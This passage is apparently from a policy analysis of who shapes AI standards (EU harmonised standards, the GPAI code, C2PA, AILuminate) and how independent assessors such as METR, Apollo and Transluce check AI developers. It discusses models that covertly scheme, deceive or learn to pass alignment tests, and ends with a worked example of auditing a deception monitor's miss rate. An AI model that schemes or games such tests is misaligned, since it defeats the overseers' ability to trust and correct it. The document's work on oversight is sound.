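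In ISO/IEC 42001, risk means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is about risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a hiring model wrongly rejects 200 disabled applicants a year, few of whom are likely to sue. A company could rate this as a small risk to itself, although it is serious for the applicants. The expert said that the international definition would also have let companies weigh harm to people's rights against opportunity and profit.

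The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. JTC 21 then went through it line by line, keeping what fitted and departing from it elsewhere, to produce EN 18286. The large firms evidently lost on the main question, even with an editor in both committees.

The firms may still have benefited. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, and some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected that large firms wanted delays so that the work would stay at the international level, though no document confirms this. The firms may also have got much of their preferred text into the parts that JTC 21 kept. More than a third of the standards under development closely resembled international ones, and company employees had edited six of the seven international standards with a named editor. Later editing may not remove the advantage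 of having written the first draft.

A researcher could compare EN 18286 with ISO/IEC 42001 clause by clause, but this would not show who proposed or opposed each clause. The EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that the public interest requires disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. That ruling should now apply to EN 18286, but the Commission argues that it does not extend to drafts and minutes, and that releasing them would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

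Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who oversees the conduct of EU institutions. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration by the Commission and concluded that the standards get "meaningful substantive review" before the Commission approves them. She also asked the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. Her inquiry concerned the Commission's conduct, so it did not determine how much influence companies had over the drafts.

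The group had also asked for conflict-of-interest rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission replied that such rules would keep AI providers out and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. This is a good argument against excluding companies, but a much weaker one against making consultants name their clients. Karen Yeung and her colleague Shaw would go further, proposing that the Commission preside over politically contested digital standards, in the form of common specifications (University of Birmingham, *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*).

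### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

For general-purpose models, the EU used a code of practice instead of waiting for standards. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, wrote the drafts. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part. They could send comments and attend general meetings, but only model providers had dedicated workshops with the chairs.

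Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process" (Agence Europe, *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*). They also said that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet (2025), *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Unequal access is well documented in this process, and unlike in JTC 21, anyone can compare the three drafts, which appeared between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text of July 2025.

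| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final code |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | On the list of risks that every developer of the most capable models had to assess, then moved to an optional list in the third draft | Not among the four risks that every such developer has to assess, but developers have to look for other risks, including to fundamental rights |
| Data obtained from others | The third draft asked developers to make reasonable efforts to learn whether copyright holders had objected | No such measure |
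| Outside evaluation | Included, with exceptions | Still included, with exceptions for models no riskier than earlier ones and for developers who cannot find a qualified evaluator |
| Serious incidents | The first draft dealt with reporting in general terms | Deadlines from two days to 15, depending on the harm |

The first two rows fit the complaint that the code grew weaker, although the final version partly restored the duty to consider fundamental rights. The other two rows do not, because the code kept outside evaluation despite some developers' objections and made the rules on incidents more precise. The final code also requires companies to say who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains.

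Even the first row doesn't show that companies caused the change. The four remaining risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Researchers who worry about catastrophes also had reason to want such a short list, and some of them were chairs. Telling the two explanations apart would require the companies' comments on each draft and notes from the workshops.

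Meta took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and then refused to sign it. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If Meta had controlled the text, it would not have needed to refuse it. But signing is voluntary, so developers could negotiate knowing that they could refuse, and the chairs had a reason to write a text they would sign. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet its obligations under the AI Act in some other way.

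### Standards that firms make among themselves

Companies also write standards outside the formal bodies, where they can decide who joins and who votes.

| Project | Who takes part | Who decides | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA, a format for recording where a picture or video came from | Technology and media companies, with some non-profits | A steering committee, mostly of companies | Some cameras, phones and image generators; patchy on social media |
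| AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots | Companies, universities and non-profits in MLCommons | A working group, by consensus where possible | MLCommons has graded many leading models; no legal duty to use it |
| Frontier Model Forum, which publishes guidance on testing advanced models | Only companies that develop such models | The member companies | Mainly its members |

Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC, Intel, Arm and the start-up Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) in 2021. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024. Under the C2PA format, a camera or image generator attaches a signed record to each file. The record includes a digital fingerprint of the content, so software can detect whether someone has altered the picture without updating the record.

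Other members can contribute to the drafting, but the steering committee approves the specification. This gives the committee formal control, and outsiders can't appeal to anyone comparable to the Commission. Outsiders have still had some influence. The human rights organisation Witness led work on how the format might harm people and argued that journalists and activists should not have to identify themselves, and the specification does not require them to. But companies had little to lose by agreeing, so this is weak evidence of what happens when interests conflict.

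Adoption has depended on each company's interests. Leica sold a camera with the technology in 2023, and OpenAI began adding the records to its generated images in 2024. Social media platforms have been slower to show the records to viewers, and many remove them when a user uploads a file. Meta and Google run such platforms and sit on the steering committee, so companies that take part in a standard have not always implemented it.

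From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect and display provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body, which in practice probably means C2PA. If so, legislators would give legal weight to a text that companies approved among themselves, without the assessment that the Commission carries out before it cites a European standard.

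AILuminate, by contrast, produces a grade. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium, released it in December 2024. The test sends a chatbot thousands of prompts on 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and child sexual exploitation, and another set of models evaluates the replies. MLCommons keeps about half of the prompts secret.

MLCommons assigns most of the grades by comparing a chatbot with a reference based on existing smaller models that anyone can obtain. If the reference gives unsafe replies to 2% of prompts, a chatbot that does so for between 1% and 3% is "good" and one that does so for less than 1% is "very good". Only "excellent" has a fixed limit, of 0.1%. A consortium of developers thus set a standard under which "good" means roughly as safe as models that are already available. Someone judging whether a chatbot was safe enough for children might choose a very different threshold.

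However, none of the models in the first set of results got "excellent", and OpenAI's GPT-4o got only "good". Companies that wanted flattering results could easily have made the top grade less demanding. The scale may be relative because there is no agreed level of safety.

The Frontier Model Forum is the clearest case of company control. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members fund it, and only they can govern it. It publishes guidance on subjects such as testing for dangerous biological knowledge, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Three of the members are planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would do more formal work.

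But the forum's guidance is voluntary. It matters more when somebody else gives it force, which has started to happen indirectly. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to explain how they incorporate standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks. A document that the forum's members wrote for themselves could count as such a practice, though the law does not require regulators to accept it as sufficient.

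### Do Not Track

In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's technical standards, set up a group to standardise a browser setting called Do Not Track. The group has since closed, so the case shows what happened after the arguments over the text. When the setting was on, the browser added a signal, "DNT: 1", to every request it sent to a website. The signal was easy to define, but the group also had to agree on what a website should stop doing when it received one.

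The W3C group's members included browser makers, advertising companies, academics and privacy campaigners. Campaigners wanted sites to stop collecting most data about people's browsing. Advertisers wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as measuring audiences, and to give up mainly its use for targeted advertisements. W3C groups try to reach consensus, and if a group can't, its chairs settle the matter.

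In February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance, an industry body, promised at a White House event to respect the choices people made in their browsers about tracking. A few months later Microsoft said it would turn on the Do Not Track setting by default in Internet Explorer 10. Advertisers objected that a default was not a choice, and some refused to honour the signal from that browser. In July 2013 the chairs of the W3C working group rejected the advertising industry's proposal as the basis for the standard, and the alliance left the group that September. The W3C closed the group in January 2019 without a finished standard, because too few sites had adopted Do Not Track.

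The chairs' most important decision went against the advertisers, but it made little difference because most websites could ignore the signal without penalty. The firms had power because the standard needed their cooperation after the working group had finished, so counting their seats in the group would have missed most of that power. The large technology firms also did not act together. Microsoft, which sold advertising itself, did more than anyone to undermine the deal that other advertisers wanted.

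Legal backing can make a privacy signal enforceable. Global Privacy Control, which came after Do Not Track, uses much the same technology to tell websites about a user's wishes, but California treats it as a valid request to stop the sale of personal data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million in a case brought by the state's attorney general, partly over its failure to process such signals.

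The comparison applies best to voluntary schemes. A developer can decline to publish an AILuminate grade, and a platform can strip C2PA records until a law forbids it. The comparison applies less well to EN 18286, because a provider that ignores the standard must still comply with the AI Act and loses an easy way to prove that it does. But the EU postponed parts of the Act while it waited for standards, so a delay in a European committee can have a milder version of the effect that advertisers had by withdrawing.

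### What would show control

To show that firms control a standard, one would have to establish that they won most disputes over clauses where they opposed most other participants, and that nobody else had a realistic way to overrule them. Winning alone isn't enough, since an engineer at IBM may win an argument because she is right. Control would also matter little if the standard had no effect on people outside the firms.

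No case here clearly meets that test. The Commission overruled the firms on the disputed point in EN 18286. Some changes to the code of practice favored the firms and others went against them, and the public record does not show who caused most of them. The Frontier Model Forum's members have complete control of their documents, but these are not binding on anyone. C2PA comes closest, because a committee made up mostly of companies has the final say and California is about to give such specifications legal weight. However, there is no record of the firms overriding serious opposition there.

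The evidence that firms can delay a standard, or make it ineffective by ignoring it, is stronger than the evidence that taking part gives them control. Do Not Track shows that ignoring a standard can make it ineffective. The delay to ISO/IEC 42001 is consistent with firms slowing a standard down, but the claim that the delay was deliberate rests on suspicions from anonymous sources. Changing who sits on committees would do little about either problem. A legal deadline that holds even if the standard is late would do more, provided that regulators have guidance ready for companies that need it.

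Much of the evidence for JTC 21 probably exists already. When national bodies comment on a European draft, they fill in a form that gives the clause, the proposed change and the reason, and the committee records its response. The forms list the national body but not the company whose employee suggested the change. If CEN and CENELEC published the forms and added each contributor's employer and, for consultants, their client, researchers could see who won each dispute over the risk management standard while national bodies still had time to object.

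## Whether independent assessors can check the firms

How well even a good standard works depends on who applies it, and the EU's AI Act lets many providers assess their own systems against the standards. Many people in the field therefore think that firms can keep building assurance tools, but that someone else should choose the tests, run them and publish the results. In the hiring example, the vendor could supply the bias toolkit but could not keep the 30-point gap between qualified applicants out of the auditor's report.

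### Two versions of the middle position

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring expertise that an internal review lacks. It also warns that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most. It adds that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a company whose chatbot had given dangerous medical advice could defend itself with a certificate that covered only hacking.

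Commercial auditors hold a similar view and would profit if it were adopted. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they start, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. She thinks a firm deserves scrutiny if it assesses controls that it helped a developer design. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, adds that rules would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

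Both firms would gain business if developers had to hire accredited auditors, and strict entry rules could shut out universities and charities. But the argument about undercutting is still sound, because buyers who can't tell a thorough audit from a cursory one will usually choose the cheaper, cursory one.

The middle position works only if assessors have all five of the following: access to the system, income that doesn't depend on a favourable result, a say in what they examine, freedom to publish, and the competence to do the work.

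### How Facebook shut out the Ad Observer researchers

In 2020 researchers at New York University released Ad Observer, a browser extension for studying political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers who installed it sent the researchers copies of the ads they saw, along with Facebook's explanation of why each ad had reached them. Facebook's public library of political ads left out most of this targeting information.

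Facebook told the researchers to stop that October, arguing that the extension broke its terms and endangered users' privacy. On 3 August 2021 it disabled the accounts of Laura Edelson, Damon McCoy and others on the project, who lost access to the official data they had used to study ads and misinformation. Facebook cited its privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, but two days later a commission official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had reviewed the extension and was satisfied that it respected privacy.

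Facebook had some reason to worry, because the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which led to the settlement, began when an academic collected users' data through an app. But Facebook was the company under study, and it alone decided whether this justified shutting the researchers out. The researchers had nobody to appeal to.

Platforms have since closed many of the interfaces that outsiders relied on, or started charging for them. Twitter ended free access in 2023, and the reported price for large volumes of data started at about $42,000 a month. In August 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following how posts spread. Academics and non-profits can apply to use its replacement, but most newsrooms can't. EU law now requires the largest platforms to share data with approved researchers. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for obstructing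 researchers' access to public data.

### Legal protection for outside researchers

An outsider can test a chatbot through an ordinary account. But red-teaming often means asking for things that the terms of use forbid, so the developer can close the account, as Facebook did. In March 2024 more than 300 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to promise not to sue people, or close their accounts, for testing models in good faith and reporting faults responsibly.

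A US Senate bill, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, would protect researchers and journalists who collect public data from platforms while safeguarding users' privacy. Senators announced a draft in December 2021 and introduced the bill in 2022 and again in 2023, but Congress has not passed it. Criminal law is already less of a threat to researchers than it was. In a case brought by researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination, a court ruled in 2020 that merely breaking a site's terms is not a crime under the main federal hacking law. But a company can still sue researchers for breach of contract or, more quickly and cheaply, close their accounts.

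These protections would help with products already on sale, but they would not let anyone see an unreleased model, its training data, or its conversations with the company's staff.

### Whether inside access helps or traps assessors

Auditors disagree about whether to accept access on a company's terms. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that auditors inside a company get more data and cooperation, but warn that internal audits can rule out remedies such as abandoning the system. Early external audits of facial recognition and criminal risk scores, done without the companies' cooperation, helped campaigners get some of those systems changed.

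Apollo Research tests whether AI models scheme against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is also sending staff to OpenAI, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that such work can't replace other forms of oversight. The laboratory will continue its public research.

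*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR, a non-profit evaluator, is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can take away any authority it has. The essay also suggests that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade real oversight. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and METR has since published findings that Anthropic may not have welcomed. The point about authority still stands, because METR, unlike the government supervisors who work in a bank's offices, can be dismissed by the firm it checks.

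An assessor who refuses inside access to an unreleased model has almost nothing to examine. It is probably better to accept the access, publish its terms, and make sure that other people keep testing from outside.

### Who pays, and who picks the assessor

Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) says each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

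Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. Accenture as a whole would hardly depend on the money, but Faculty, the specialist unit that leads the work, might. Accenture also set up a joint business group with Anthropic in December 2025 to help clients use Claude, so a damning evaluation would hurt a product that its own consultants recommend.

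The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* is more hopeful about paid auditors. The campaign group points out that accounting firms stake their reputations on their work, and that Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving them. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress later banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and set up a public body to inspect audit firms.

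A developer that picks its own assessor can get a lenient result even if every assessor is honest. Suppose five assessors each have a 50% chance of failing a borderline model, independently of one another. If a public fund assigned one of them at random, the model would fail half the time. If the developer could sound out all five before hiring one, it would find someone willing to pass the model 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵).

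Assessors can also refuse payment. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, and METR relies on donations. But assessors can still have other ties to the firms. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant would normally have to decline to audit a friend or former partner.

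### Who sets the scope

An assessor who agrees to answer a narrow question can give an honest answer that misleads people. Desai describes a firm that tests a few safety controls and reports favourably, and customers take the report as approval of the whole system.

OpenAI published its preferences for outside assessors before it chose any. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company named four areas and seven principles. OpenAI then announced agreements with four organisations in November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes many of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

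| Assessor | Task | Limits and freedoms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Tests four claims agreed in advance |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, including failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | Sees selected tests and can ask for more, but OpenAI decides |
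| Goodfire | Analysing what happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Mowshowitz thinks the four are good choices, though Goodfire's task looks to him much like contract work. Goodfire reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for over $5 billion, so it may be less eager to please than an ordinary contractor.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access." Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell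 OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

A narrow scope isn't always a fault, since six people can't examine everything in four months. The approved list is a more serious problem, because an employee who knows about a hidden failure is unlikely to mention it if the employer will hear about the conversation first.

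Transluce has a partial remedy for disputes over scope. It will report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how those refusals affected its conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to grant access, but if it refuses, readers still won't know what Transluce would have found.

### What assessors can publish

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). In practice, that power has been broad.

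METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but can't check METR's reasoning. This matters because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it.

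METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Redactions seem to have mattered less earlier in the year. In February and March, METR examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, each of which gave it access to its most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Deeper access may lead to heavier redaction, because assessors who see more could reveal more. Alternatively, the later study may have dealt with information that competitors would value more.

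OpenAI's agreements also bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it found that an unreleased model deceived people and the released ones didn't, its public report could include only the finding about the released models. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which Transluce can also approach directly about disputes.

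According to Constantin, OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish. Security researchers often allow this, because early publication can help attackers. The delay is harder to justify when an assessor finds that a company broke a safety promise, because attackers can't exploit that finding.

### Competence and accreditation

An honest assessor with full access can still be wrong. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because nobody has a settled method for measuring it. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without making them safer.

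An older METR post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, says that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants embedded evaluators such as METR to take on the much bigger job of verifying that companies keep their safety commitments. METR has six people at Anthropic to do this.

Accreditation is the usual way to vouch for assessors, and it works well if they follow an agreed method. For example, an accreditor can give two auditors the same hiring records and check whether both get an impact ratio of 0.84. Assessments of loss of control have no agreed answer to compare with, so an accreditor could check little beyond staff training, record-keeping and conflicts of interest.

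Desai thinks assessments need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who are used to examining controls and evidence. She praises the new offering from the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company for combining the two. It pairs an established accountants' examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests should suit an agent that a business buys and keeps updating, but repeating a test doesn't make it valid, so they don't solve Cotra's problem.

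### The White House accord and two ways of following it

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that may bring outside assessors into more of the industry. The signatories called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). The accord's four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

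Anthropic and OpenAI both signed the accord and connect their work with outside assessors to it. The table compares the accord, as Desai describes it, with what the two companies have done.

| | White House accord | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Desai mentions no rule | METR relies on donations; Anthropic supplies equipment and workspace | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers its computing, equipment and workspace |
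| Who sets the scope | Developers bring in assessors to check whether their controls work | Anthropic has promised a broad role, from checking safety commitments to reporting incidents | OpenAI and each assessor agree on it in advance |
| Who can redact or delay | Desai mentions no rule | Anthropic can redact non-public information but can't veto the conclusions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
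| What is undefined | Who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires, how to handle conflicts of interest | Common standards for access and reporting; long-term funding | Common standards; the details of a fuller Transluce assessment planned for 2027 |

The two companies' arrangements already differ a good deal, and another signatory could do much less. It could hire the firm that designed its controls, have it examine one minor risk, and still report that it had kept its promise. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. But Anthropic wrote that test for itself, and it gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish.

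### Britain's plan for a profession

The British government is trying to build up the assessors first. In its September 2025 roadmap, it acknowledged that third-party firms face many barriers. It considered certifying professionals, certifying their processes, and accrediting firms, and decided to start with the professionals. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

An AI Assurance Consortium followed in June 2026. BCS, the professional body for people who work in IT, chairs it, and the trade association techUK leads its Industry Advisory Group. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists three tasks for the first year: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework for different roles, and a map of the information that assessors need from their clients. A certification scheme may come later, probably starting with auditors.

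The information map could be the most useful of the three. Each assessor now has to negotiate access alone, and a client can call any request unusual. A published list would make a refusal harder to defend, though it would not require anyone to hand over data.

techUK wants the companies that build, buy and deploy AI to have a voice throughout the work. Buyers have good reason to want demanding assessments. Developers will be helping to define what an assessor may reasonably ask of them, which is the same difficulty that arises on standards committees. It would help if the consortium published who had proposed or opposed each item on the map.

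### State laws and federal bills

Three American states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026, and the Transparency Coalition helped lawmakers with some of them:

| State | Law | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | Requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year; sets rules on access, keeping records and publishing results |
| California | SB 813 | Has a state agency convene working groups to write standards and procedures for outside verifiers |
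| California | AB 1405 | Creates a register of AI auditors and bans unregistered people and companies from offering or conducting audits |
| Virginia | HB 797 | Has a legislative commission study how to license auditors, with a bill possible in early 2027 |

Of the three, only Illinois requires frontier developers to give an auditor access. But if developers can choose and pay their own auditors, they can still look for a lenient one. California deals mainly with auditors' competence, and its ban on unregistered auditors could hinder independent research. If officials interpreted "audit" broadly, a university team might have to register before testing a chatbot without the developer's permission, and a similar rule would have added to the obstacles the Ad Observer researchers faced.

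Congress has also been considering outside assessors. The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. Three later proposals were pending in early December, according to the news site Transformer. The FRONTIER Act would place outside evaluators in the leading laboratories. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

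Government evaluators would solve the problem of payment, since the companies would neither choose them nor pay them directly, and they would have an authority that METR lacks. But the government would have to recruit them, and it has struggled to keep a director at the centre that tests advanced models. Outside evaluators are easier to find, as OpenAI's four agreements suggest, but they need a law to stop the company from dismissing them.

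### Which conditions the arrangements meet

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to meeting all five conditions. METR has deep access, its income comes from donors, and its staff are among the most experienced in the field. It is weaker on publication, because of the redactions, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. OpenAI's assessors have less access and narrower tasks. Transluce meets the condition on payment, and all four have relevant expertise.

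The accord guarantees none of the five in Desai's account. Illinois gives access and publication a legal basis, which no voluntary scheme can do, but does not settle whether auditors will be financially independent or competent. California and Britain are working on competence. Nobody has yet combined the Illinois audit duty with California's register and an assessor that the developer doesn't choose, though no technical obstacle prevents it.

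### When assessors rely on the developer's tools

Even an assessor who met all five conditions might have to use the developer's software. For example, METR will examine OpenAI's monitoring records, and OpenAI's systems determine what those records contain. Transluce's task is to judge OpenAI's tests, so it can hardly avoid using them.

An assessor can use a developer's tool and remain independent if the assessor can check the tool. Suppose a developer gives an auditor 1,000 conversations between a model and its users. The developer's software has flagged 20 of them as deceptive, and the auditor agrees with all 20. The auditor then reads a random 200 of the 980 unflagged conversations and finds three more deceptive ones. At that rate, the whole unflagged set would contain about 15 (3 ÷ 200 × 980), so the software would have caught about 20 of the 35 deceptive conversations, or 57%.

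The estimate is rough because the sample contains only three cases. The number of missed conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 42, so the software caught between about a third and nine tenths of the deceptive ones. Even this rough estimate shows that the auditor shouldn't report "20 deceptive conversations in 1,000" as the model's true rate. Reading another few hundred conversations would narrow the range.

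The auditor in this example needs only the unflagged conversations and the freedom to judge them by a different definition of deception, not a rival toolkit. Transluce should be able to do this kind of check under its agreement with OpenAI, which gives it many transcripts and lets it use some of its own tools. An auditor who received only the 20 flagged conversations could check whether the software was right about those, but could not find out what it had missed.
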